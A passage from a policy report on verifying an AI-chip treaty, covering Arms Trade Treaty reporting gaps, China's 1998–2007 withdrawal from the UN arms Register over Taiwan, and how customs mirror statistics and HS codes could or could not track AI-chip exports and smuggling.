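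Comparing reports has exposed errors where they are detailed enough. For 2015, Ireland declared that it had imported no major weapons, but Sweden reported sending missile launchers there. Bosnia and Herzegovina declared no exports, while Serbia reported receiving 540 large-calibre artillery systems from it. Bales and Mutschler found some kind of discrepancy in almost every report, and took this as a sign both that reporting was poor and that comparison can reveal such problems.

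### Reporting rates and confidential reports

The secretariat's figures, which Nijs presented on 27 August 2026, show how many of the required reports have arrived. The "first count" is the share that had arrived by the parties' next conference, usually about three months after the deadline.

| Calendar year | Reports due | First count | Count in August 2026 | On time | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
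| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 49% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% | 41% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 42% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 50% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | Not given | 77% | 38% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 44% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 44% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 35% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% | 46% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 44% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 41% | 30% |

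The 61 percent for 2025 is based on 70 reports, a total that Control Arms also cited from the secretariat's website. Comparing it with the 87 percent for 2015 exaggerates the decline, because governments have had ten years to send in late reports for that year. The first counts for each year, which are a fairer comparison, fell from 72 percent for 2015 to 54 percent for 2017 and have since recovered to around 60 percent. Late reports can still change a year's total considerably. Between March and August 2026 the secretariat received 11 overdue reports, five of them from Seychelles.

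The reporting rate fell mainly because the treaty gained members that did not report, while the early reporters mostly continued. Of the 53 states that met their reporting duty for 2015, 49 had also reported for 2023 by October 2025. By then, 23 parties had sent none of the reports due from them, and 17 of those were small island states or among the least developed countries. Two of the 23, the Central African Republic and Togo, have since filed their first reports. For many of the others, a lack of staff and records is probably a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

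A government can choose to restrict its report to the secretariat and the other parties by ticking a box. Article 13(3) requires the secretariat to make reports available to the parties but does not mention the public. For 2015, only Slovakia and Moldova had kept their whole reports confidential by September 2016, and Moldova said it did so by mistake. The share of reports kept confidential rose to about a third for 2020 and has stayed near 30 percent since 2023. According to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), 15 states have only ever reported confidentially and another 17 have alternated between confidential and public reports. Brazil and China, both significant arms exporters, are among those that have never published a report.

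Officials of other treaty parties can still compare a confidential report with its mirror report, because they have access to both. Researchers and journalists, who made all the comparisons described here, cannot read confidential reports. Governments have shown less interest in such comparisons. Bales and Mutschler noted that no government criticized current reporting practices at the 2016 conference.

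### Do the reports justify the effort?

In *The Failure of Conventional Arms Reporting Under the Arms Trade Treaty*, Bromund (2018), then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed the treaty, made three complaints about the reports. First, they are late. Only 36 of the 89 reports due for 2017 arrived on time, and even governments that meet the deadline report transfers five to 17 months after they happen. Second, they are inaccurate. The ATT Monitor had checked 1,923 transfers that parties to the treaty reported making with one another in 2016 and found a matching report for 172, or 9 percent. Only 31, or 1.6 percent, matched exactly. Third, hardly anyone uses them. In Bromund's account, campaigners choose a war that is already in the news and then consult the reports to confirm who supplied the weapons.

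No more than half the reports have arrived on time in any year. Bromund also observed that the number of reports fell from 51 to 50 to 48 in the first three years, even as membership grew. That decline was temporary, because late reports have since raised the total for 2017 to 67.

Bromund's matching figures do not support his conclusion that 98.4 percent of the reports are "unreliable or unverifiable". If one government reports a licence for 60 rifles and the other reports a delivery of 20, the reports do not match exactly, even though both governments have followed the treaty. Bromund did not separate such cases from omissions and errors, or from cases in which the partner had filed no public report. His 1.6 percent is also not comparable with Wezeman's 25 percent for the UN Register, because Wezeman's figure covered only major weapons, allowed some difference in numbers and left out partners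 that had not filed. Still, only 172 of the transfers had a counterpart of any kind, so in 2016 outsiders could rarely use one party's report to check another's.

The figures for small arms suggest that a treaty can produce useful reports, although Bromund argued more broadly that it cannot, because governments that want to publish their arms exports can do so without one. In the first year of ATT reporting, 58 parties reported on their trade in small arms, whereas 23 states gave that information to the UN Register, which had invited it from all UN members since 2003. UNIDIR's *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, puts the number of parties reporting in 2025 at 77 and credits the treaty with a notable effect, particularly on African states. For transfers in general, 61 percent of the ATT parties required to report for 2025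 have done so, while the 75 UN members that filed with the Register during 2025 make up 39 percent of the membership.

Some of this difference is due to which states joined the treaty. States that ratify it are likely to be more willing to report than those that stay out, and the United States, Russia, India, Israel, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were not parties in early 2022. At that time the parties included 17 of the 25 largest exporters of major weapons but only eight of the 25 largest importers, according to the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Annual Reports* (2022). Six of those eight importers already had to report, and all six had done so every year. They are a small group of mostly wealthy states, but their record is encouraging because importers' reporting has been the weaker side of the UN Register.

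The legal duty therefore seems to have produced more reports, but not to have made them much easier to compare. Control Arms judged that only 23 percent of the parties had sent a report for 2024 detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent". The reporting form is still optional, though Bales and Mutschler recommended making it mandatory, with one definition of a transfer. They also recommended reporting numbers of weapons instead of values, because prices vary widely and are a weaker guide to fighting power.

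### Which event a chip register would count

The same choice would arise in a register of AI chips, with more events to choose from. Suppose a country's cloud provider orders 60,000 chips from abroad, and the exporting government licenses up to 70,000 to allow for a later addition. If the delivery is under way and the data center is half built on 31 December, five different totals would be correct, depending on which event the register counts.

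| Event | Chips by 31 December | Who has the record | Weakness as the event to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 60,000 | Seller and buyer | The buyer may cancel or postpone |
| Export licence | 70,000 | Exporting government | Sets a maximum, and some sales need no licence |
| Shipment | 40,000 | Seller, carrier and customs | Chips may go to a server maker in another country first |
| Installation | 25,000 | Data center operator | Leaves out chips in storage |
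| Switching-on | 20,000 | Data center operator | Outsiders can hardly observe it |

Orders and licences would give early warning of what a country is likely to have next year, but they are poor measures of what it has now. Counting chips when they are switched on would come closest to measuring what an AI agreement would be concerned with, because chips can't train models until then. This count would also be the hardest to check, because the operator may be the only party with a record and can turn chips on or off within minutes.

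Confusion is most likely in a register where suppliers count shipments and states count installed chips. In the example, the two counts would differ by 15,000 chips, all in a warehouse or in transit. A state hiding 15,000 chips in a secret data center would produce the same difference. Governments could argue over the difference for months, as they could over the 60 vehicles.

Delivery to the data center's owner seems the best event to count, because the supplier has the delivery note and the buyer has the goods. The supplier would have to be the company that sold the finished servers, since a chipmaker may know only that it shipped the chips to a factory. The state's declaration could then list the chips its companies had received, with separate columns for those installed and those running, much as Denmark separated licensed armoured vehicles from delivered ones. Chips in storage would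 appear in the received column, and inspectors could ask to see them.

The register would also need to collect reports more often than once a year. On the ATT's timetable, other governments might not learn of chips delivered in January until the end of May the following year, by which time the buyer could have installed them and trained a model. If reports were due two months after the end of each quarter, the longest delay would be five months.

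## China's withdrawal from the UN Register over Taiwan

A register must also define which buyers and sellers it covers, and governments can disagree about that even when they accept the rest of its rules. China stopped reporting to the UN Register in 1998 because the United States was including arms shipments to Taiwan in its own reports. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as a province. China resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States agreed to leave those shipments out and the United Nations changed the Register's rules.

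### The American note and China's protest

China reported in each of the Register's first five years, although it often complained that the requirements were too burdensome and might threaten its security. Its return for 1996 listed 137 exports. Beijing had taken over China's seat at the United Nations from Taipei in 1971, so the United Nations did not ask Taipei for returns.

The United States first included transfers to Taiwan in its return for 1996. According to Chalmers and Greene, China responded in 1997 that these transfers were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the United Nations to delete such entries from future reports. The United States still listed its shipments for 1997, but in a footnote outside the main table: 30 M-60 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine AH-1 attack helicopters and 248 AIM-7 missiles.

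The form's layout probably explains the footnote. The buyer's column is headed "Final importer State(s)", so entering Taiwan there would have meant calling it a state. The United States had stopped treating Taiwan as one in 1979, when it switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing. But the footnote still put the shipments in a UN document that otherwise listed only trade between states.

China filed no return for 1997 and announced its withdrawal in early November 1998. According to *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998), Li Changhe, speaking for China, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Register should record only transfers between sovereign states and that Taiwan, as a Chinese province, had no place in it. He called the American entries for Taiwan a violation of China's sovereignty and interference in its internal affairs.

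Deen reported that Washington insisted on listing all its transfers to Taiwan, but not why. Its case for the sales themselves rests on the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to supply the weapons Taiwan needs for self-defence. In a 1982 joint communiqué, Washington told Beijing that it intended to reduce the sales gradually. The Arms Control Association (2012) explains that the United States regards the communiqué as a political document and the act as binding law.

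The dispute did not change American reporting for several years. For 1998 the United States reported 355 weapons for Taiwan, more than for any other buyer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. 1998 Data for the UN Conventional Arms Register* lists 120 battle tanks, 52 combat aircraft and 153 missiles and launchers among them. The United States exported no battle tanks to anyone else that year.

### How China came back

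In 1999, Chalmers and Greene suggested that exporters could leave sales to Taiwan out of the Register if China would not otherwise take part, and report them instead to their own parliaments and within smaller groups of states. They thought there was a strong case for reporting arms sent to Taiwan, because a war there was a serious danger. But they feared that a long Chinese absence would damage the Register's legitimacy and encourage other reluctant governments to weaken it.

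Governments adopted much the same solution seven years later. A group of experts from 20 states, including China and the United States, finished reviewing the Register on 28 July 2006 and recommended that states report only transfers between UN members (United Nations, 2006). The rule did not mention Taiwan, but the Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Continued Upswing in 2005* explained that it was meant to make China's return easier. The UN General Assembly endorsed the recommendations on 6 December 2006 and changed the scope of the Register to match.

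The United States last reported transfers to Taiwan in its return for 2005, dated 5 June 2006. A note below the export table lists 52 amphibious armoured vehicles and 80 missiles and launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006* reported in 2007 that Washington had agreed the previous summer to leave Taiwan out of future returns. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Register of Conventional Arms 2007*, the return for 2006, has no entry or note for Taiwan.

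On 3 September 2007 China announced that it would resume reporting to the UN Register. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) that "the country concerned has stopped the above-mentioned behaviour". The Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* gives China's first export totals after the gap.

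| Year of transfers | China's return | Taiwan in the American return |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 137 exports | Included for the first time |
| 1997 | None | 347 items |
| 1998 | None | 355 items |
| 2005 | None | 132 items |
| 2006 | 387 exports | Left out, by agreement |
| 2007 | 120 exports | Not included |

China's behaviour in 2007 suggests that its complaint about Taiwan was not a pretext, even though it had never liked the Register's demands. It resumed reporting soon after the American entries stopped, and it reported more exports than it had for 1996. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China announced on the same day that it would also start reporting its military spending to the United Nations, so its general attitude to openness may have changed as well.

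The wider damage that Chalmers and Greene feared did not occur, at least not at first. Participation in the Register peaked with the reports on 2001 transfers, while China was absent.

### What the Register lost

While China was absent from the Register, its trading partners' reports still showed some of its arms trade. Pakistan reported receiving eight missiles and launchers from China in 1997, and Bangladesh reported receiving 232 Chinese tanks in 1998. Ukraine reported sending China 363 air-to-air missiles in 2005.

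Taiwan could not file a return, so the American note was the Register's only entry for Taiwan's imports, and nothing replaced it when it disappeared. The note had also affected totals for the American arms trade. The Arms Control Association's count of 1,724 American exports for 2005 includes the 132 items for Taiwan, and would have been 1,592 without the note.

Most of Taiwan's other suppliers had never reported their sales. In 1997 France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan, worth 62 percent of France's arms exports that year, and left them out of its return. By SIPRI's estimates, Taiwan was the world's largest arms importer in 1997. China's exports that year were about $170 million of a world total of $25.2 billion. For 1997, at least, dropping the American entries would have removed more information from the Register than China's absence did. The comparison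 is harder over a longer period, and Chalmers and Greene were arguing more about the Register's standing than about the amount of data in it.

The public record of American shipments to Taiwan continued after 2006 but became less precise. The United States had planned to keep reporting them outside the Register, and its return for 2007 refers readers to a State Department web page for "additional information on transfers involving the U.S." Yet the Arms Control Association wrote in 2012 that no new data on the specific weapons delivered to Taiwan had appeared since 2006. Either the web page did not list those weapons or the association did not know that it did.

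The association could still give the value of government-to-government deliveries, which was $777 million in fiscal year 2007 and $713 million in 2010. These totals do not show how many aircraft or missiles were delivered.

The United States also announces large arms sales to Taiwan before it concludes them. On 17 December 2025, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that manages such sales, published a notice of a possible sale of network software and equipment. Like reports of authorized exports under the ATT, these notices show approvals, not deliveries. The notices on the agency's *Major Arms Sales* page list the buyer as the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States, which represents Taiwan in Washington but is not an embassy.

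### Why the dispute matters for AI chips

Taiwan was a buyer in the arms dispute, but in a register of AI chips it would be the most important producer, because TSMC and several of the largest server makers are Taiwanese. A chip register that adopted the 2006 rule would leave out every shipment to or from Taiwan.

Suppose Nvidia sells 40,000 chips, made in Taiwan, to a Taiwanese server maker, which installs them in 5,000 servers and ships the servers to a data center in Malaysia. The United States would not report the sale, because the buyer is in Taiwan, and Malaysia would not report the import, because the seller is. Malaysia might still include the chips in its compute declaration, but the other parties would have no official report of the delivery to compare with it.

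China might argue that data centers in Taiwan belonged in its own declaration, which it could not complete without data from Taipei. If the treaty left these data centers out, companies from any country could place chips there without any government declaring them.

China would also have more influence over the rules than it had in the UN Register. The Register operated for nine years without China, but an agreement to limit powerful AI systems would make little sense if China stayed out. The other parties would therefore have more reason to accept a gap in the record than they had in 2006, although the gap would cover far more of the trade.

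### Ways of recording Taiwan

The Register already had the simplest solution, a standing note that a listing implies nothing about sovereignty. The United Nations (2006), in its compilation of the returns for 2005, stated that the names in them implied no opinion "concerning the legal status of any country, territory or area". It had printed the same disclaimer in 1998. China stayed away throughout, so the note evidently did not meet its objection. A disclaimer may help governments that want to take part but fear setting a precedent, but China wanted the entries removed.

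Reporting by customs territory has a better record. The World Trade Organization admits territories that run their own trade policy, whether or not they are states, and China, Hong Kong and Macao are all members. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", or Chinese Taipei for short. China accepted this while it was refusing to report to the UN Register.

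The UN's trade database, Comtrade, does not name Taiwan and records its trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", a label that some governments also use for Asian trade whose partner they have not identified. This works for general statistics, but a chip register would need a code that covered only Taiwan.

A customs label might not have ended the arms dispute, because China objected to the sales themselves as well as to the implication that Taiwan was a state. Chip sales should be less contentious, because China buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan and does not treat that trade as illegitimate. But it might still object to a register of advanced chips if it thought the register would help the United States enforce its export controls.

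Companies could also report instead of governments. A report from TSMC or Foxconn would identify a legal person, much as the American sales notices name a representative office, and would not need a column for the exporting state. It would still need the location of each factory and data center, but street addresses or coordinates would be enough.

BAE Systems' announcement of its Typhoon deliveries is only a partial precedent, because the company chose to publish the figure. Companies may also withhold the information a register would most need. When the US Commerce Department asked chip companies in 2021 for data on their inventories and sales, TSMC replied but held back data on individual customers. Someone would have to compel fuller reports and check them. The government in Taipei has the most direct authority over companies on the island, so the treaty would need a way to work with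 it.

Nuclear inspections are a precedent for that. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear material in Taiwan, which it calls "Taiwan, China" in its reports, although Taiwan is not a member. The inspections continued after China joined the agency in 1984, but they rest on agreements from 1969 and 1971. A treaty on AI chips would have no earlier agreement to continue, so China would have to accept such an arrangement from the start.

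## What customs statistics can and cannot show about AI chips

Customs statistics avoid most of the dispute over Taiwan. Malaysia's trade bulletin, for example, labels Taiwan a province of China but lists it in a separate row. Economists have also used paired export and import records to detect tax evasion. The published figures are much less useful for AI chips, because they group the chips with other computer equipment and usually give values in dollars.

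### The mirror ratio

Suppose country A sells goods to country B. Let *X* be the exports to B that A's customs office records, and *M* the imports from A that B's office records. The mirror ratio is *R* = *M* / *X*, which equals 1 if the two offices record the same value. The table shows how different circumstances would change the ratio for a sale of $100 million.

| Circumstance | A's exports to B ($m) | B's imports from A ($m) | Ratio |
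|---|---|---|---|
| Both offices record the sale price | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B adds $3m of freight and insurance | 100 | 103 | 1.03 |
| A tenth of the goods are at sea on 31 December | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| A tenth of the goods were made in a third country | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| A tenth travel through a hub, which A records as the destination | 90 | 100 | 1.11 |
| The buyer understates the value by a fifth | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
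| B adds $3m of freight, and the buyer understates the price by $3m | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Only the last two rows involve a false declaration, and in the last row it leaves no trace because the freight cancels it out.

Freight and insurance raise the ratio because most countries value exports at the port of departure ("free on board") but add insurance and freight to the value of imports. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026) follows both conventions. The difference can be large for bulky, cheap goods, but it is probably only a percent or two for AI servers because a single machine can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

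The two offices may also name different partner countries. An importing country often records where goods were made (the country of origin), while an exporting country records where they are going, as far as the exporter knows. Some countries instead record the country that sent the goods (the country of consignment). Even the origin of a single product can be complicated. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled on a company's plan to assemble Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, in Mexico from computing trays made in Taiwan and ship it to the United States. The agency decided that the rack's origin was Taiwan for the purpose of special duties, because the trays perform its essential function. It also decided that the rack qualified for the lower duties that the United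 States gives to goods originating in North America.

If American trade statistics followed the first of these answers, Mexico would record an export to the United States, while the United States would record an import from Taiwan. Taiwan would already have recorded an export of trays to Mexico. All three records would be accurate, but the mirror ratio between Mexico and the United States for this rack would be zero. Anyone who added up every country's exports would also count the same 72 chips twice.

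Trading hubs cause the same problem on a larger scale. Hong Kong's trade was 259 percent of its GDP in 1998, according to Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, because most of the goods it handled were only passing through.

Traders also make false declarations. Many import duties are a percentage of the value, so a buyer saves money by declaring a low price or a product code with a lower duty. A seller facing export restrictions has a reason to hide what the goods are.

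### How Fisman and Wei detected tax evasion

A single ratio can rarely separate false declarations from honest causes of a mismatch, but a pattern across many products can. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. They reasoned that if importers were evading tax, China's figures would fall further short of Hong Kong's for products China taxed more heavily.

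For each six-digit HS code, they measured the gap as log *X* − log *M*, which is zero when the two figures are equal and positive when China recorded less than Hong Kong. They defined the tax rate as China's tariff plus its value-added tax. They chose 1998 because China kept the same tariffs all year.

They started with 5,113 product codes. They excluded 2,820 with missing trade data and another 250 within which the tax rate varied, leaving 2,043. They then dropped the products for which Hong Kong's own goods made up less than 1 percent of its shipments to China, which left 1,663.

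They found that each additional percentage point of tax widened the gap by an estimated 2.93 percent. A product taxed ten points more than another would therefore have a mirror ratio about a quarter lower. They found little sign of evasion at tax rates below 29 percent, but it rose steeply above the median rate of 34 percent.

Fisman and Wei also found evidence of how importers evaded tax. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was wider when similar products under the same four-digit heading had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring goods as those lower-taxed products. In 1996, China's tax rates for furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points within a heading, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, and that difference shrank to about 3 percent. Fisman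 and Wei found limited evidence that importers understated prices and, after accounting for mislabelling, no sign that they were hiding goods from customs altogether.

The size of the gap alone would have been misleading. For the average product it was negative, because China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded exports of its own goods. The authors attribute this to Chinese customs officers counting some foreign goods that had passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's. Their method still works because the officers had no reason to make this error more often for highly taxed goods. However, it shows only a general pattern and could not have shown that any particular shipment was fraudulent. Even after the authors averaged the products at each of the 42 tax rates to reduce the noise, taxes explained only 23 to 28 percent of the variation in the gap.

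The method depends on one side having a reason to lie and the other having none. Hong Kong's exporters did not have to pay China's import taxes, so the authors could treat Hong Kong's figures as accurate. With smuggled AI chips, the incentive is mostly reversed. American export controls, which have restricted the chips that can go to China since 2022, give the exporter a reason to disguise the goods, while the importer's tax saving is small or nil. A smuggler who described servers as something else when they left Malaysia but truthfully when they arrived in Hong Kong would push the ratio for servers above 1, but using the same false description at both ends would leave the ratio unchanged.

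### Which codes cover AI hardware

The first six digits of an HS code are the same in every country that uses the system, and the first four are called the heading. AI hardware falls under several headings, depending on how far assembly has gone. Nvidia publishes the codes it assigns to its products but, according to its *Export Regulations*, does not guarantee that they are correct. *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, an article on the computer news site Tom's Hardware, gives the codes for Nvidia's servers and boards. The table lists these with the other relevant codes.

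| HS code | AI hardware it covers | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8471 (whole heading) | All complete AI servers | Laptops, tablets, desktop computers, ordinary servers |
| 8471.50 | Nvidia's DGX and HGX servers, the GB300 rack and its trays | Ordinary servers and other processing units |
| 8471.80 | Some boards that carry AI chips | Other units that work as part of a computer |
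| 8473.30 | Nvidia's boards and cards, as Nvidia classifies them | Gaming graphics cards, motherboards, computer cases |
| 8542.31 | Bare chips that nobody has yet mounted on a board | Processors and controllers of every kind |

Code 8471.50 covers processing units, with or without storage or an input or output device in the same housing. It is not limited by speed, price or purpose, so it can cover both a web server and a rack for training AI models. The American ruling on the GB300 classified the finished rack under 8471.50.0150, a line named "Other". The rack's computing trays, which hold four AI chips each, also fall under 8471.50. The same 72 chips would therefore appear under the same six-digit code as 18 items if shipped in trays, or as one item if shipped in a finished rack.

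Countries may add their own digits after the sixth, and these differ. Dell (2019) lists a single laptop model under 8471.30.0100 for the United States and under variants such as 8471.30.12, 8471309000 and 84713010 for other jurisdictions. Comparisons between countries therefore usually stop at six digits, as Fisman and Wei's did, and lose any finer distinction in one country's data.

The United States has an export line that separates graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, from other bare chips. According to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a copy of an entry in the Census Bureau's list, exporters report how many of these GPUs they ship. But the line's name does not distinguish chips for video games from chips for data centers, and the line would not cover GPUs already mounted in servers.

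### An American heading for two AI chips

The closest known thing to a separate customs code for AI hardware is a US tariff heading from January 2026. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January, and a U.S. Customs and Border Protection notice (2026) assigned these goods the heading 9903.79.01. The heading applies to products that fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 and contain a chip of a specified performance, so it covers both boards and complete servers.

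The annex, reproduced by the customs broker GOMSA (2026), defines the chips by the speed at which they exchange data with their memory, in gigabytes per second, and by their total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. A chip that performed 1,000 trillion of these per second on 8-bit numbers would have a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000.

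| Measure | First range | Second range |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 14,000 to 17,500 | 20,800 to 21,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,500 to 5,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

A chip must fall within both limits of the same column. The ranges are so narrow that the government could name the chips they cover, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in its fact sheet, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent noted in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). Another heading, 9903.79.03, exempts the same chips from the duty if the importer says they are for use in American data centers, as the law firm White & Case describes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The United States could therefore count some imports by type of chip and by declared use.

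This heading shows that a customs office can define AI chips by performance instead of using a description such as "processing units". But it would need considerable changes to support a mirror check. It covers only two products and only imports into the United States, so the exporting country's figures have no matching line. It also applies to articles that contain a chip, so an importer could declare a server with eight H200s as one item.

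Governments could make their records comparable by adding the same national digits to the ordinary codes, with the same performance threshold, and asking traders for the number of AI chips as well as the number of boxes. The ratio would then compare numbers of chips, so freight, insurance and low prices would no longer distort it. It would still depend on traders declaring their goods honestly, and it would miss chips that never cross a customs border, such as those that Huawei makes and sells within China.

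### Taiwan's exports and Malaysia's imports

Taiwan's trade with Malaysia shows how little can be learned from the existing codes. In May 2025 the market research firm TrendForce published *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), but its figures were for Taiwan's exports of computer equipment, not only GPUs. These exports to Malaysia exceeded $2.74 billion in April and $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce got the figures through a Taiwanese news site and a post by a user of X.

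The news reports disagreed on Taiwan's figures for March. TrendForce put exports of computer systems that month at $2.401 billion, up 1,390 percent from $161 million in March 2024. Tom's Hardware gave $1.874 billion, up 366 percent from $402 million, and credited the observation to Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power. A later Tom's Hardware article, *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025), gave $1.96 billion. The writers may have used different codes. Tom's Hardware said that Taiwan's trade office published figures only for whole headings such as 8471, whereas Heim's post referred to the narrower 8471.8. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is $527 million, enough to buy more than 23,000 chips at $22,500 each, a price from a sale in late 2024.

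A mirror check needs Malaysia's imports from Taiwan under the same code. The Malaysian bulletin does not list servers from Taiwan separately, so the ratio for this trade cannot be calculated from it. The bulletin does show that Malaysia's total goods imports from Taiwan rose 33 percent, from RM109.1 billion in 2024 to RM145.1 billion in 2025. At average exchange rates of roughly 4.6 and 4.3 ringgit to the dollar, that is a rise from about $24 billion to about $34 billion.

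These totals allow a rough test. If Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia had continued at their January–April pace, they would have reached about $19 billion for 2025, some $14 billion more than in 2024. Yet Malaysia's imports of everything from Taiwan rose by only about $10 billion. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Taiwan's computer exports may have slowed after April. Heim suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat a new American export rule, due to take effect on 15 May.
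- Malaysia may have bought less of other goods from Taiwan.
- Malaysia may have recorded some of the computers under another country of origin, or not as imports at all if they were only passing through.

The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of them requires anyone to have lied.

Shipping time would blur a monthly comparison even if both countries used the same code. Suppose a fifth of each month's exports reached Malaysian customs in the following month. Using the monthly series from Tom's Hardware, and ignoring freight, Malaysia's imports would look like this:

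| Month in 2025 | Taiwan's exports ($m) | Malaysia's imports if a fifth arrive a month late ($m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 627 | 726 | 1.16 |
| March | 1,960 | 1,693 | 0.86 |
| April | 2,740 | 2,584 | 0.94 |

An analyst who saw only the March figures might suspect that $267 million of computers had gone missing, although all of them had arrived by the end of April. Comparing totals for a quarter or a year reduces this problem but also delays any warning.

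Even a perfect match between Taiwan's export figures and Malaysia's import figures would show only that the computers had reached Malaysia, and many buyers had a legitimate reason to send them there. Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tom's Hardware cited press reports describing Chinese companies as the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centers. A company that wanted to smuggle servers onward would have had no need to hide their arrival, since importing them was lawful, so any false declaration would be more likely when they left.

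Malaysia's export statistics reveal little about that second journey. Its re-exports rose by a quarter in 2025, from RM293 billion to RM366 billion, and made up 23 percent of its exports. Its recorded exports to China and Hong Kong together rose by only RM8.5 billion, or 3 percent. Few of the servers may have gone there, but a fall in exports of other goods could also have offset a large flow of servers. Smugglers would also have good reason to understate the value or name another destination.

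### From dollars to numbers of chips

To compare trade data with a compute declaration, an analyst would have to convert dollars into chips. That requires a price per chip and an estimate of how much of the reported trade value was spent on AI chips, and both are uncertain.

Prices per chip varied widely across three reported deals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,400 each. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported from court documents that a company called Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, the circuit boards that connect Nvidia's H100 chips. That is $22,500 per chip if each board held the maximum of eight. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* described Chinese orders worth over $16 billion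 for more than 1.3 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, or about $12,300 each.

The table applies these prices to the $2.74 billion of goods that Taiwan reportedly exported to Malaysia in April 2025, with AI chips making up different shares of the total. The rest would have been laptops, ordinary servers and the other components of AI servers.

| Share of value spent on AI chips | At $30,400 each | At $22,500 each | At $12,300 each |
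|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90,000 | 122,000 | 223,000 |
| 75% | 68,000 | 91,000 | 167,000 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 61,000 | 111,000 |
| 25% | 23,000 | 30,000 | 56,000 |

The largest estimate is about ten times the smallest. The H20 column is the least likely to apply, because Nvidia made that chip for a different market. Even without it, the estimates run from 23,000 to 122,000. The analyst would still have to convert any of these counts into H100-equivalents. An inspector checking a national stock of 200,000 chips would learn almost nothing from an estimate this uncertain of a single month's exports.

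The estimate would improve if the customs office also published the number of items. Suppose the heading contained *N* items worth *V* dollars in total, some of them laptops at price *p* and the rest AI servers at price *s*. The number of servers would be (*V* − *pN*) / (*s* − *p*). With 100,000 items worth $2.74 billion, laptops at $800 and servers at $300,000, that gives about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips at eight per server. If servers cost $250,000 instead, it rises to 85,000 chips. This range is much narrower, but the calculation assumes that the heading contains only two kinds of product. A few hundred racks with 72 chips each, or a large batch of ordinary servers, would make the estimate wrong. The two countries may also report quantities in different units. Fisman and Wei had to exclude some products from their analysis of quantities, mainly because China reported weight where Hong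 Kong reported the number of items.

### What shipment records add

In some countries, researchers can see the declarations for individual shipments, often through companies that sell trade data. Besides the quantity and value, a declaration may list the sender, the buyer and a description of the goods. If it includes the chip model, researchers mostly don't have to guess the model from the customs code and price.

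*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, reports that Etron Vietnam Technologies, a Vietnamese company, sent two shipments of Nvidia A100 chips, the predecessors of the H100, to a company in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. One shipment had eight chips and the other 16. The electronics trade association linked the sender to a Chinese company's website, and a press article identified the Hong Kong buyer as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a listed Chinese manufacturer. Vietnam's export totals would not have revealed any of this, because they would have combined the 24 chips with thousands of other computer parts.

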